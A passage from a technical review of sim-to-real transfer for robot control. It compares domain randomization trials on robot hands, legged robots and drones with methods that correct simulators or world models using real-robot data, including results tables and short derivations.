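The researchers also retrained the policy with memory while holding one parameter or group of parameters fixed at a time instead of randomizing it. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 5 of 17 attempts when trained with a fixed time between actions, 3 of 12 without sensor noise, 13 of 27 with fixed puck friction, and 14 of 22 with fixed arm masses. Randomizing the time between actions and adding sensor noise therefore seem to have mattered more than randomizing mass. The fully randomized policy still succeeded in 91% of attempts with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck, which made it slide differently.

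None of these trials tested precision. An attempt counted as a success if the puck ended within 70 mm of its target, a tolerance 2,800 times the 0.025 mm that the tight peg can shift.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a much harder task. They trained a policy for a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm to one requested orientation after another. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one orientation, or reached 50 orientations.

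The researchers knew that their simulator applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real ones, and that it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. They first calibrated it against the hand, then randomized its parameters over mostly narrower ranges than Peng and colleagues had used, such as 30% either way for friction and 5% for the size of the block. They also added rough versions of effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the drive, delays, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block. To see what each addition contributed, they left out one group at a time, retrained the policy and gave it ten attempts on the real hand.

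| training simulators | median rotations in a row | worst and best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| everything randomized | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| no sensor noise | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| fixed physical parameters | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| no added effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| nothing randomized | 0 | 0 and 6 |

Each row is a single trained policy, so luck in training may explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 13 and 2. Leaving out sensor noise did little harm because the tracking system was very accurate. When cameras estimated the block's position instead, leaving it out cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

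Two policies without memory reached medians of 3.5 and 3. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran these attempts at a different time from the others, and repairs had changed the hand in between, so the comparison is less reliable. The simulation results are better evidence that the policy used its memory to adapt. In simulation, memory improved performance only with randomization. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, its memory could be used to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

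Randomization did not close the reality gap. The policy achieved 50 rotations in simulation but a median of only 13 on the real hand. Some failures had causes that none of the randomized simulators included, such as a screw hole in the real hand that sometimes caught an edge of the block. The hand also failed after a few rotations of a ball, perhaps because the researchers had not varied the parameters for rolling.

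A year later, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced manually chosen randomization ranges with an algorithm that generates increasingly difficult simulators during training. They too found that policies with memory showed clear signs of learning during an attempt.

More recent work also randomizes the simulator but models motors and touch in more detail. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), by ByteDance's research group Seed, describes a trial on a five-fingered hand with 12 motors. For every training attempt, the simulator draws new values for each motor's slack, strength and loss of torque at speed. OpenAI had withheld touch readings from its policy because they were hard to simulate. Seed's simulator approximates them from the distance between each of 600 virtual sensors and the object's surface.

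The real hand turned a cube about one axis in 90-degree steps, with no training on hardware. In ten attempts it averaged 25.1 consecutive steps, with a range of 8 to 55. Without any touch information, it averaged 1.1. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because turning about a single axis is easier and the hands differ. Seed's comparisons removed sensors and rewards but never the randomization, so the trial does not show how much randomization contributed.

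Randomization ranges have not narrowed over the years. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint stiffness and damping by factors from 0.3 to 3.0, the same range that OpenAI used for damping in 2018. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) draws the hand's friction coefficient from between 0.2 and 1.0. Both draw the physical parameters once for each simulated robot instead of once per attempt. *DexMimicAnything* trains on 16,384 simulated robots at once, so its policy still trains on thousands of different parameter combinations.

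### When a randomized policy transfers

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how much return a policy trained in randomized simulators can lose on the real robot. It assumes that the real robot is exactly one of $M$ simulated systems, but nobody knows which. Each attempt lasts $H$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Among policies with memory, training finds the one with the highest average return over the $M$ systems. The loss is how far this policy's return on the real system falls below that of the best policy for that system.

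Chen and colleagues prove that the loss grows no faster than $\sqrt H$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on the loss per step roughly halves when attempts become four times as long. If any two systems in the set react clearly differently to some action in some state, the loss grows only like $\log^3 H$, because a policy can identify the system early and lose almost nothing afterwards.

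For the first step of the proof, suppose that some policy loses at most $C$ on every system in the set, for example by experimenting until it has identified the system and then acting optimally. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is at most $C$ and its losses on all $M$ systems add up to at most $MC$. Since no policy beats the best policy for a system, no loss can be negative, and the loss on the real system is therefore at most $MC$.

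A policy without memory cannot identify the system, and its loss can grow in proportion to $H$. The linear example $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -kx_t$ shows why. It is stable only if $a-k$ lies between -1 and 1, so when training draws $a$ from the range 0 to 2.2, no single gain works for all of it. A policy that remembers its last reading and command can calculate $a = (x_{t+1}-u_t)/x_t$ after one step, with some error from noise, and then choose a suitable gain.

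The guarantee depends on two conditions that often fail on robots. The first is that a policy can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. Without it, an experiment may do permanent harm, so the loss can be proportional to $H$. A walking robot that falls while learning how slippery the floor is, or a robot that jams a peg, may not get a second attempt.

The second condition is that the set of simulators includes the real robot's dynamics. If every simulator in the set softens contact in the same way, varying the friction coefficient will not produce one with hard contact. For continuous ranges, Chen and colleagues require only that training sometimes draws a system close to the real one, but their bound is divided by the probability of doing so. Doubling the ranges of all 95 parameters of the puck task would divide that probability by $2^{95}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$.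 With those 95 parameters randomized, the real arm still succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts, so engineers cannot use the bound to decide how many parameters to vary.

Fujinami and colleagues have sharper results for linear systems with quadratic costs. They fit a model to $N$ experiments and compare certainty equivalence with two methods that allow for errors in the fit. Domain randomization minimises the average cost over the region estimated to contain the true parameters, while robust control minimises the worst-case loss over that region.

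With enough data, the extra cost shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for all three methods. Domain randomization matches certainty equivalence, apart from constant factors, but the known bound for robust control is worse by up to a factor equal to the number of unknown parameters. This factor is 18 for a system with three states and three commands, and it applies in full when uncertainty about only one parameter matters. Fujinami and colleagues believe that robust control is less efficient, and their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

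With little data, the order can reverse. In one of their examples, the true $a$ is 1.05, the fitted value is 1.01 and large commands are heavily penalised. Certainty equivalence chooses a gain of 0.0424, which leaves a multiplier of 1.0076, so deviations slowly grow without limit. Robust control and domain randomization both avoid such a gain if the range of values they consider includes the true one, because the worst-case penalty and the average penalty would be infinite. In simulations of a three-dimensional system, both methods found a stabilising controller from fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did. A proof supports this advantage only for robust control.

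These results assume that training finds the best policy for the whole range, which is not guaranteed. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, prove that gradient descent finds it for linear systems if the sampled systems are similar enough. For a system with $a$ near 1.1, the proof requires values of $a$ within about $10^{-7}$ of each other. Engineers train on ranges millions of times wider, and many increase the difficulty gradually. In *DexMimicAnything*, for example, random pushes on the object grow from zero to full strength between the 2,000th and the 12,000th of 40,000 training iterations.

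### What wide ranges cost

The linear example also shows how much a wide range can reduce performance. Suppose a simulator has $a = 1.1$ and an engineer trains a policy without memory, $u = -kx$, on values of $a$ spread evenly around 1.1. The next table gives the best gain $k$ for each range and how much the resulting policy's control cost exceeds that of the best policy for the real system.

| $a$ during training | gain $k$ | extra cost if the real $a$ is 1.1 | extra cost if the real $a$ is 1.6 |
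|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 only | 0.70 | 0% | 162% |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.85 | 3.6% | 36% |
| 0.2 to 2.0 | 1.07 | 21% | 3% |

The middle range is cheap insurance. The widest one is a bad bargain unless the simulator may be very wrong.

A wide range can also reduce precision, because a policy with a higher gain reacts more strongly to measurement errors. If the sensor's readings scatter by 0.02 mm and nothing else disturbs the system, the position scatters by 0.015 mm with a gain of 0.70 and by 0.021 mm with a gain of 1.07. With the higher gain, the position spends 76% of the time within the 0.025 mm that the tight peg allows, down from 90%. A policy with memory loses less precision because it can lower its gain once it has identified the system.

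Randomization also increases computing time. OpenAI's policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block in a single simulator, and about 100 years to do equally well in the randomized ones. On OpenAI's computers, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

### Trials that question randomization and realism

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the four-legged Laikago robot without randomizing the simulator. The real robot trotted and paced without further training, and the trotting policy stayed upright with 10 kg of extra load. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer policies for similar gaits to a Laikago unless they also adapted the policies on the hardware.

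Xie and colleagues traced the difference to the design of the policy. When the policy did not receive the body's estimated velocity, the pacing robot fell sideways. When they made the joints four times stiffer, the trotting robot moved rigidly and mishandled footfalls that came earlier or later than expected. Randomizing masses, joint gains and delays fixed neither problem. It also made the original trotting policy more cautious, lowering its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

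Randomization did help with delays. A policy trained without it tolerated delays of up to 17 milliseconds, and one trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32. The Laikago's delay is under 4 milliseconds, so it did not need the extra tolerance. Xie and colleagues recommend testing in simulation which errors make a policy fail and randomizing only those.

Xie and colleagues' advice fits the puck trials, in which a fixed delay did great harm, but this does not show that other robots can do without randomization. They point to a quadruped with long delays that needed randomized delays, and to the ANYmal, which needed a better model of its motors. They also found that ground friction caused no significant trouble, whereas fixing the puck's friction in training roughly halved the arm's success rate. A walking robot can correct a small slip at the next step, but a puck's path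 depends directly on friction.

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) went further and removed the physics from the simulator. Its policy uses a depth camera to steer a walking robot to a goal through unfamiliar rooms. In the simulator without physics, the robot has no moving legs. Once a second, the program moves it according to the commanded velocity, unless it would hit something. The realistic simulators calculate joint torques and foot contacts 240 times a second.

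On Boston Dynamics' Spot, the policies from the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs. Policies from two realistic simulators succeeded in 40% and about 67% of 15 runs each, and often got stuck near obstacles. Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The policies from the realistic simulators had adapted to the peculiarities of the simulated legs, since they also did much worse when tested in the other realistic simulator. The crude simulator also ran faster, so its policies learned from ten times as much experience in less than half the time.

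The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of realism and speed, because the simulators differed in both. An engineer with a limited computing budget faces the same combination, though, so the comparison is still fair in practice. Adding random errors of the size measured on the real Spot to the crude simulator's motion made the robot's paths about five percentage points more efficient. This agrees with Jakobi and colleagues' findings on measured noise.

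The crude simulator could leave out the legs because Spot's built-in controller moves them using its own feedback. The policy only chooses a direction and a speed, and it succeeds if the robot stops within 42.5 cm of the goal. OpenAI's block trials are the best counterexample to relying on a crude simulator, since the policy trained without randomization or added effects achieved a median of zero rotations. Truong and colleagues also limit their claim, writing that accurate simulators remain essential for dexterous manipulation and for controllers that move the legs directly.

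## Robot trials of models corrected with real data

Domain randomization trains a policy on thousands of simulated variations of a robot because nobody knows exactly how the real one behaves. Engineers can also run the real robot, measure how far it departs from the model's prediction, and use the difference in training. *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) describes an early version of this approach that needs few real trials. The method tests each policy on the real system and uses the model only to decide how to change the policy.

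### Real trials with a crude model

Suppose an archer aims at the bull's eye and the wind carries the arrow 30 cm to the right. For the next shot, the archer aims 30 cm to the left. This takes no model of the wind, only the knowledge that moving the aim moves the arrow by about as much. The University of Washington's *Iterative Learning Control*, a set of lecture notes, uses a similar example to explain the algorithm, which repeats three steps:

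1. Run the current policy on the real system and record the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$.
2. At each time step, add to the model the error it made there, so that the corrected model reproduces the recorded run exactly:

$$\hat f_t^{\text{new}}(s,a) = \hat f_t(s,a) + \bigl[s_{t+1} - \hat f_t(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

3. Use the corrected model to find the small change in the policy that raises the return fastest, and make that change.

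The added term is a fixed number at each time step, so it does not change the model's derivatives, which describe how much the next state changes when the state or the action changes a little. The derivatives still come from the crude model, but the algorithm now evaluates them along the path the robot really took. A gradient computed purely in the model has errors from both the derivatives and the path, and the real trial removes the error from the path.

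In an earlier example, a gripper and peg that weighed 100 grams more than the model assumed hung 12 mm too low. The model has the wrong mass, but it correctly predicts that raising the target by 1 mm raises the peg by about 1 mm. If the peg actually rises by 0.9 mm for each 1 mm, three corrections reduce the error from 12 mm to 1.2, 0.12 and 0.012 mm, which is within the 0.025 mm that the tight peg allows. In general, if $b$ is the real effect of a command and $\hat b$ the modelled effect, each trial multiplies the error by $1 - b/\hat b$. The error shrinks as long as $b/\hat b$ lies between 0 and 2. A model that overestimates the effect only slows learning. One that underestimates it by more than half, or gets its direction wrong, makes each trial worse than the last.

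In the general theory, too, if the model's derivatives are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones and the real system is smooth enough, the computed gradient differs from the true gradient by at most $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ depends on the size of the problem and the length of the run. If each update also searches along the computed direction for the best real return, the search stops only where that direction no longer improves the real return. At that point the true gradient is no larger than the error in the computed one. So if the derivatives are accurate, the policy ends up close to a local optimum, however wrong the model's predictions are.

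This theory assumes a deterministic system that always starts from the same state, and the method is best at removing errors that repeat. The two robots from the discussion of hard tolerances both need to be within 0.05 mm. One always aims 0.1 mm to the side, with a scatter of 0.02 mm, and succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. If it measures one miss and subtracts it from the next target, its success rate rises to 92%. The other has no offset and a scatter of 0.1 mm. The same correction lowers its success rate from 38% to 28%, because the random error it subtracts won't recur.

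Contact is also a poor fit because a peg resting on the plate beside a hole stays at the same height when it moves a little, so the derivative of its height does not show where the hole is. Even on suitable systems, according to the lecture notes, the policy tends to oscillate around the optimum instead of settling.

Abbeel and colleagues tested the method on a radio-controlled car and in a flight simulator. A model alone was inadequate for the car because the weave of the carpet was enough to pull it off the path planned with a linear model. With a crude model and a few real trials, the algorithm reached near-optimal performance. According to Stanford's project page, an extension of the idea later helped to design controllers for a real autonomous helicopter.

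The correction in step 2 is a list of numbers for one particular run. When the robot has to make a different movement, the list no longer applies and the trials have to be repeated. Later methods therefore look for corrections that carry over from one movement to another.

### Fitting the simulator's parameters

System identification keeps the simulator's equations and searches for the physical parameters that best reproduce recordings. Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, did this for a six-jointed arm and ten simple tasks. In two of them the arm only moves, and in the other eight it also moves an object without grasping it. For each candidate set of parameters $\mu$, they sent the simulated arm the commands that the real arm had received and computed

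$$\text{error}(\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert w_t - \hat w_t(\mu)\rVert + \lVert o - \hat o(\mu)\rVert,$$

where $w_t$ is the recorded position of the wrist, $o$ is the object's final position and hats mark the simulated values. (The last term drops out when there is no object.) An evolutionary algorithm searched over 31 parameters, including masses, friction and each joint's maximum torque and speed.

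Tuning reduced the error by 53% to 91% on the tasks with objects, but by only 32% and 14% on the two without, compared with the best of five physics engines at their default settings. Each task was fitted separately, with its own parameters and choice of engine. When one set of parameters had to serve all ten tasks, the total error fell from 2.30 to 1.74, whereas the errors of the ten separate fits add up to 0.62. The arm's real masses and motors are the same in every task, so some parameters in the separate fits were probably compensating for other errors. A policy trained in such a simulator may do well on the fitted movement but badly on others.

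Adding more parameters did not solve the problem. Going from 31 to 57 raised the best error from 0.05 to 0.24 on one pushing task and from 0.06 to 0.56 on another. The larger set contains the smaller one, so a fit at least as good must exist, but the search did not find it within the available computing time.

### Learning the missing acceleration

A residual model adds a learned term to a simulator's equations to capture effects that the equations leave out, which no parameter value can reproduce. The best-known example is the drone that beat human racing champions. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* that Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) calibrated their racing simulator with nearest-neighbour regression and Gaussian processes, two methods that estimate the simulator's error from the most similar recorded moments. They fitted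 these corrections and retrained the policy before the race, so the policy stayed fixed in flight.

Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, do the same while the drone is flying. Their basic model contains only thrust and gravity:

$$\hat a = c\,R\,e_3 - g\,e_3,$$

where $c$ is the thrust per unit of mass, $R$ is the drone's orientation, $e_3$ is the upward direction and $g$ is gravity. The training target for the residual is the measured acceleration minus the modelled one, $a_{\text{res}} = a_{\text{measured}} - \hat a$. A small neural network learns to predict it from the drone's position, orientation, velocity and commands, and the simulator then uses $\hat a$ plus the network's prediction. To keep the network from changing abruptly between nearby states, the training loss also penalises large weights.

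Three processes run in parallel. The drone flies and stores its last two seconds of data when hovering, or the last five when following a path. Every three seconds, a computer on the ground refits the residual. Every five seconds, it spends about 1.5 seconds improving the policy in the corrected simulator, then sends the new version to the controller.

Pan and colleagues improve the policy by following the gradient of the reward through a simulated flight. The simulation includes the learned residual, but the gradient passes only through the simple model. Passing it through the residual as well made training about 30% slower without a clear benefit. The 2006 method also used data to determine the trajectory and a crude model to determine which way to adjust the policy.

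Pan and colleagues measured the benefit in a detailed flight simulator instead of real flight. They compared the method with a policy trained under domain randomization, with randomly varying pushes of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. That policy also estimates the push in flight. The table gives the average distance from the hovering target.

| policy | no push | push of 0.5 m/s² per axis | push of 2 m/s² per axis |
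|---|---|---|---|
| simple model, no adaptation | 12.8 cm | 32.8 cm | 122.8 cm |
| randomized training | 1.3 cm | 0.9 cm | 23.1 cm |
| adapted in flight | 1.5 cm | 0.8 cm | 10.5 cm |

Within the range of its training, the randomized policy was as good as the adapted one. When the drone flew a circle, the randomized policy was more accurate under the small push, which was within that range (an error of 4 cm against 13.5 cm). Under the large push it crashed, while the adapted policy kept flying with an error of 35 cm. The randomized policy also needed about two hours of training in advance, while the adaptive method trained its starting policy in 15 seconds.

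Pan and colleagues bolted a stand under a small drone, raising its mass from 190 to 260 grams, and pointed a fan at it. The policy compensated after two or three updates. A larger drone that at first tracked a figure of eight very poorly improved just as quickly. The flights compared the updated policy only with the starting policy, so the comparison with randomization comes only from simulation.

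The successor method adds rotation. In Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, the model is

$$\dot v = c\,R\,e_3 - g\,e_3 + a_{\text{res}}, \qquad \dot R = R\,[\omega_{\text{cmd}} + \omega_{\text{res}}]_\times,$$

where $v$ is the velocity, $\omega_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded rate of rotation, and $[\,\cdot\,]_\times$ turns a rotation rate into the matrix that rotates $R$. The new term $\omega_{\text{res}}$ is the difference between the rotation that the controller commands and the rotation that the drone performs. This matters at speed. If a drone that turns at 6 radians per second lags its command by 0.02 seconds, it is tilted about 7 degrees away from where the model puts it. At full thrust, that tilt alone changes the sideways acceleration by about 3 m/s². A residual on the acceleration can add the missing push, but it leaves the predicted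 tilt wrong for all the steps that follow.

Ren and colleagues also train the network to make the model's next state match the recorded one, because measured accelerations are noisy. They start every simulated flight from a state that the real drone has just visited and keep each flight short, for the same reason that Janner and colleagues use branched rollouts.

Their program then speeds up the drone along a fixed path by shortening the planned flight time as long as the predicted tracking error stays below a threshold. On a straight shuttle course, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. On a figure of eight, the final lap took 2.60 seconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.24 seconds for a drone with the same command limits and no delay. When the researchers added a 60-gram load or clipped the propellers, a single update of the residual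 removed most of the extra tracking error. The drone then settled at a lower top speed suited to its condition.

How much each part contributed is known only from simulation, where the full method was faster than versions that had only the acceleration residual or that started their simulated flights elsewhere. That comparison used a tracking-error threshold of 35 cm.

### Correcting the action

A correction can also enter the simulator through the command. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, train a network $\pi^\Delta$ that changes the action before the simulator receives it:

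$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\bigl(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

Suppose a simulated humanoid can jump because the simulator overestimates the strength of its motors, while the real robot fails to leave the ground. If the network learns to weaken the leg commands, the simulated robot fails to jump too, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator has to find a movement that works with weaker motors.

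Gao and colleagues first train a policy in the ordinary simulator to imitate human movements from video. They run it on the real robot and record the states and actions. They then start the simulator at recorded states, feed it the recorded actions, and train $\pi^\Delta$ by reinforcement learning, with a reward for ending close to the recorded next state and a penalty for large corrections. Finally, they freeze $\pi^\Delta$ and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs the policy without $\pi^\Delta$, since its motors already have the weakness that the network imitates.

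In simulated tests, subtracting the learned correction from the original policy's commands worked worse than using no correction. The subtraction matches only the next state, and it takes the robot into states where the network has little training data.

With this form of correction, the simulator still computes the result of whatever $\pi^\Delta$ does, so the robot cannot sink into the floor any further than the simulator normally allows. But the network can only produce effects that some motor command could produce. It can imitate extra friction on a peg by weakening the push, for example, but not a gust of wind on the robot's chest.

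Before using the real robot, Gao and colleagues compared the forms of correction by treating a second simulator as reality. They replayed actions recorded in the second simulator in the corrected first simulator and measured the average position error of the robot's body parts. They then retrained policies with each correction and tested them in the second simulator on the hardest movements. A run failed if the body strayed more than half a metre from the movement it was copying.

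| correction | replay error after 0.25 s | replay error after 1 s | retrained policy's tracking error | runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm | 148 mm | 100% |
| fitted parameters | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm | 165 mm | 100% |
| residual on the dynamics | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm | 137 mm | 67% |
| learned change to the action | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm | 129 mm | 100% |

Fitting the parameters made the replay slightly more accurate but the policy worse. The dynamics residual predicted better than the fitted parameters after one second, but a third of the runs with its policies failed. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The residual might have done better with a different amount of data or a different network, as it did for drones, so the table is better evidence about these implementations than about the forms of correction.

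Correcting the model for all 23 joints of the real Unitree G1 humanoid would have taken more than 400 recorded movements, and the jumps and kicks overheated the motors and damaged two robots. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage the simulator represents poorly, and 100 recordings were enough. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm on a kick that was in the data, and from 159 to 112 mm on a balancing movement that was not. The hardware trial compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one.

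### Retraining only the dynamics of a world model

A drone's state fits into a short list of numbers. When the input is a set of camera images, there is no acceleration to subtract, so the correction has to happen inside a learned representation. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, call their method SimDist. It uses a world model with separate parts:

- an encoder that turns the latest observation $o_t$ into 64 numbers, $z_t = E(o_t)$;
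- a dynamics network that predicts the next several $z$ from $z_t$, the recent history and a list of planned actions;
- networks for the reward and the value of the predicted states;
- a policy that proposes actions as a starting point for planning.

The researchers train all of them in a simulator. An expert policy with access to the simulator's exact state supplies good behaviour and the values. Half of the simulated runs start with weaker versions of the expert, saved earlier in its training, and bursts of random noise disturb the actions. The training data therefore include mistakes, recoveries and failed attempts, which were missing from the data for the world models trained only on skilled operators or on trotting.

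On the real robot, the planner tries a few hundred action sequences in the world model and prefers those with the highest predicted reward plus final value. After every round of attempts, the researchers retrain the dynamics network on everything recorded so far, and leave the other parts frozen. The loss compares predicted and encoded states:

$$\sum_{i} \bigl\lVert \hat z_{t+i+1} - E(o_{t+i+1}) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

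Because this needs no rewards from the real world, failed attempts are as useful as successful ones.

Levy and colleagues argue that the frozen parts transfer because they only have to rank states correctly for the planner. A half-inserted peg is closer to success than one lying on the table, however slippery the real table is. But friction does change the result of a particular action, which is what the dynamics describe.

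The trials covered four tasks. In two of them, a robot arm picked up a 16 mm square peg and inserted it, and picked up a table leg and screwed it in. In the other two, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked up a Teflon-covered slope with slippery covers on its feet, and across two overlapping pads of memory foam. The paper reports using 15 to 30 minutes of real data per task, though the final walking results used 32 minutes on the foam and 36 on the slope. The next table shows the number of successful crossings at three speeds, with five attempts each.

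| | slippery slope | foam |
|---|---|---|
| world model from simulation only | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| policy copied from the simulated expert | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| SimDist after real data | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IQL, a model-free method | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD, a model-free method | 0 of 15 | stopped, because it destabilised the robot |

The model-free methods started from the copied policy and received the same amount of real data and the same learned reward. On the slope, both ended up worse than the copied policy. For the arm, Levy and colleagues report that SimDist completed 1.5 to 2 times as many tasks per minute after receiving real data as before. Across the tasks, it typically scored about twice as high as the best competitor, including policies trained on 100 human demonstrations. Its lead grew when the starting positions were spread over 35 cm instead of 2 cm.

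Retraining reduced the model's prediction loss from 0.076 to 0.019 on a recorded slope run that it had not trained on. The retrained model predicted that the front left foot would slip on the Teflon, whereas before it had predicted that the foot would grip, and the planner chose different steps.

Freezing the encoder and value network was essential. When Levy and colleagues let the encoder change too, performance collapsed completely, because the frozen reward and value networks then received inputs with different meanings from those they had been trained on. Retraining the value network on the small amount of real data also made the robot lose skills it had learned in simulation.

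But the frozen value network also limits how well the robot can perform. If it gives nearly the same value to a good and an excellent real attempt, better predictions can't help the planner choose between them. Levy and colleagues expect that near-perfect success may require careful updates to the value network too. The method also depends heavily on broad simulated data. In a simulated version of the peg task, success was 90% with the full dataset, 10% with the same amount of data from the expert alone, and 6% with a tenth of the data.

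Lanier and colleagues correct a world model with a smaller change. Their method, ReDRAW, also trains the model in simulation and freezes it, but it freezes the dynamics network too and adds a second network beside it. The model describes each state by a set of categories and predicts a probability for every category. If $\hat u$ is the list of scores from which it calculates the probabilities, and $\delta$ is the new network, the corrected prediction is

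$$\hat\sigma^{\text{real}} = \text{softmax}\bigl(\hat u + \delta(z,a)\bigr),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if the simulator's scores are 2 for "the wheel grips" and 0 for "the wheel slips", the model gives gripping a probability of 88%. A correction of −3 to the first score reduces this to 27%. (Real categories have no such names, because the network invents them in training.)

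ReDRAW then trains a policy on imagined rollouts of the corrected model, whereas SimDist plans while the robot moves. For a small wheeled robot that follows a lane by camera, 10,000 recorded steps, or about 17 minutes, were enough. Lanier and colleagues found that ordinary retraining overfitted small datasets and the residual did not. ReDRAW needs an encoder that already works on real images. Its observations must also contain everything that affects the next state, so the researchers add quantities that a single image lacks, such as velocity. A peg held at an unknown angle would violate this condition. SimDist copes better with hidden quantities because its dynamics network also receives recent history.

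### How little data is enough

The amount of real data used ranges from two seconds of hovering to half an hour of walking. It seems to depend less on the robot's complexity than on how much the correction has to describe. Three numbers describe the force of a steady wind on a drone, and a hundred readings over two seconds are enough to estimate them well. Gao and colleagues needed 100 movements for four ankle joints and would have needed over 400 for all 23 joints.

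Learning a residual works much better than learning the dynamics from scratch. In Timor and colleagues' experiments, a network that had to learn a whole system reduced its error by only 12% when it received ten times as much data. A residual corrects a model that already accounts for most of the motion, and simulators supplied large amounts of data for that model. SimDist had 100 million simulated data points for the walking robot before the robot took a real step.

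The benefit of more real data also levels off fairly soon. In Gao and colleagues' simulated tests, increasing the training set for $\pi^\Delta$ tenfold, from 4,300 to 43,000 samples, lowered the retrained policy's error by 0.65%.

Because Pan and colleagues fit their residual to a short recording, it describes only the last few seconds of flight, and the drone has to relearn it whenever the wind changes. Drifting half a metre while relearning does little harm to a hovering drone, but a peg that jams during those seconds may already have damaged the part.

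### Outside the recordings

A correction is only reliable near the data that produced it. Suppose that air resistance slows a drone by $0.05v^2$ m/s² at speed $v$, and that the data come from flights at up to 2 m/s. A residual model that fitted a straight line to those data would predict a slowdown of about 0.7 m/s² at 7 m/s, but the true value is 2.45 m/s².

Ren and colleagues' drone avoids jumps of this kind because it speeds up gradually and refits the residual after every increase, so each new speed is only slightly above those already recorded. This resembles Ross and Bagnell's procedure, which collects new data by running the current policy. Ren and colleagues still list the unvisited regions as a weakness. Their drone learns only from flights that stay stable, so the model has the least data on the states just before the drone loses control.

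Pan and colleagues point out a related danger. The policy determines which data the residual is fitted to, and the residual then shapes the policy, so a bias in one can reinforce a bias in the other. They propose that the drone explore actively to reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics while it improves at the task.

At least in principle, SimDist handles this problem better than a residual trained from scratch, because its dynamics network was first trained on failures and odd movements in simulation. Retraining on real slips can therefore change its predictions for movements that the real robot has not tried. The slope results are consistent with this, but the tests used the same slope, covering and speeds as the robot's training.

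### Why better predictions helped here

In Singh's audit, 18 retrained copies of a walking network predicted better than the original, but most of them no longer produced policies that could walk. Liu and colleagues' GroundedDream and SimDist are counterexamples on real robots. SimDist isolates the effect of the dynamics model unusually well because its encoder, reward, value and planner were the same before and after the real data was added. The rise from 0 to 14 successes out of 15 on the slope must therefore come from the retrained dynamics, unless the slope itself changed between the tests.

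Three differences between the cases probably explain the contrast.

One difference is which parts of the model were retrained. Singh continued training the whole network, including the parts whose disagreement reduces the policy's reward, so a retrained copy could predict better and still penalize walking more. Levy and colleagues retrained only the dynamics, and they also saw a collapse when they let the encoder change.

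Another factor is whether the corrected error decided the outcome. A model's average accuracy over 45 quantities can improve while its prediction of a fall gets worse. On Teflon, the model predicted grip where the foot slipped, and this error made the robot fail. The data also came from the planner's own attempts, so they included the slips that the planner caused.

How the planner uses the model also matters. SimDist plans only half a second ahead when walking and one second ahead with the arm, then measures again. Alrasheed and colleagues found that such short plans fail when they are scored by distance to a goal image, however accurate the model is. SimDist instead scores the end of each plan with a value learned from an expert, which can be high even when the plan takes a necessary detour.

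This does not make prediction error a reliable guide to policy performance. The drop from 0.076 to 0.019 comes from a single run, and Levy and colleagues did not compare several retrained models to see whether the one with the lowest loss produced the best walking. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison in simulation and found that corrections trained on 1.5-second sequences gave the most accurate replays, but those trained on one-second sequences gave the best policies.

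A correction also cannot include anything that the sensors miss. The drone and humanoid trials relied on motion-capture cameras around the room, which most workplaces lack. SimDist's arm uses camera images 224 pixels wide. If such an image spans the 35 cm range of the peg's starting positions, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm, more than 60 times the 0.025 mm that the tight peg can shift. A wrist camera captures finer detail as it approaches, but an error of a few hundredths of a millimetre will probably show up first as a force or as a joint that stops short of its target.

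## Robot trials of tight-clearance assembly

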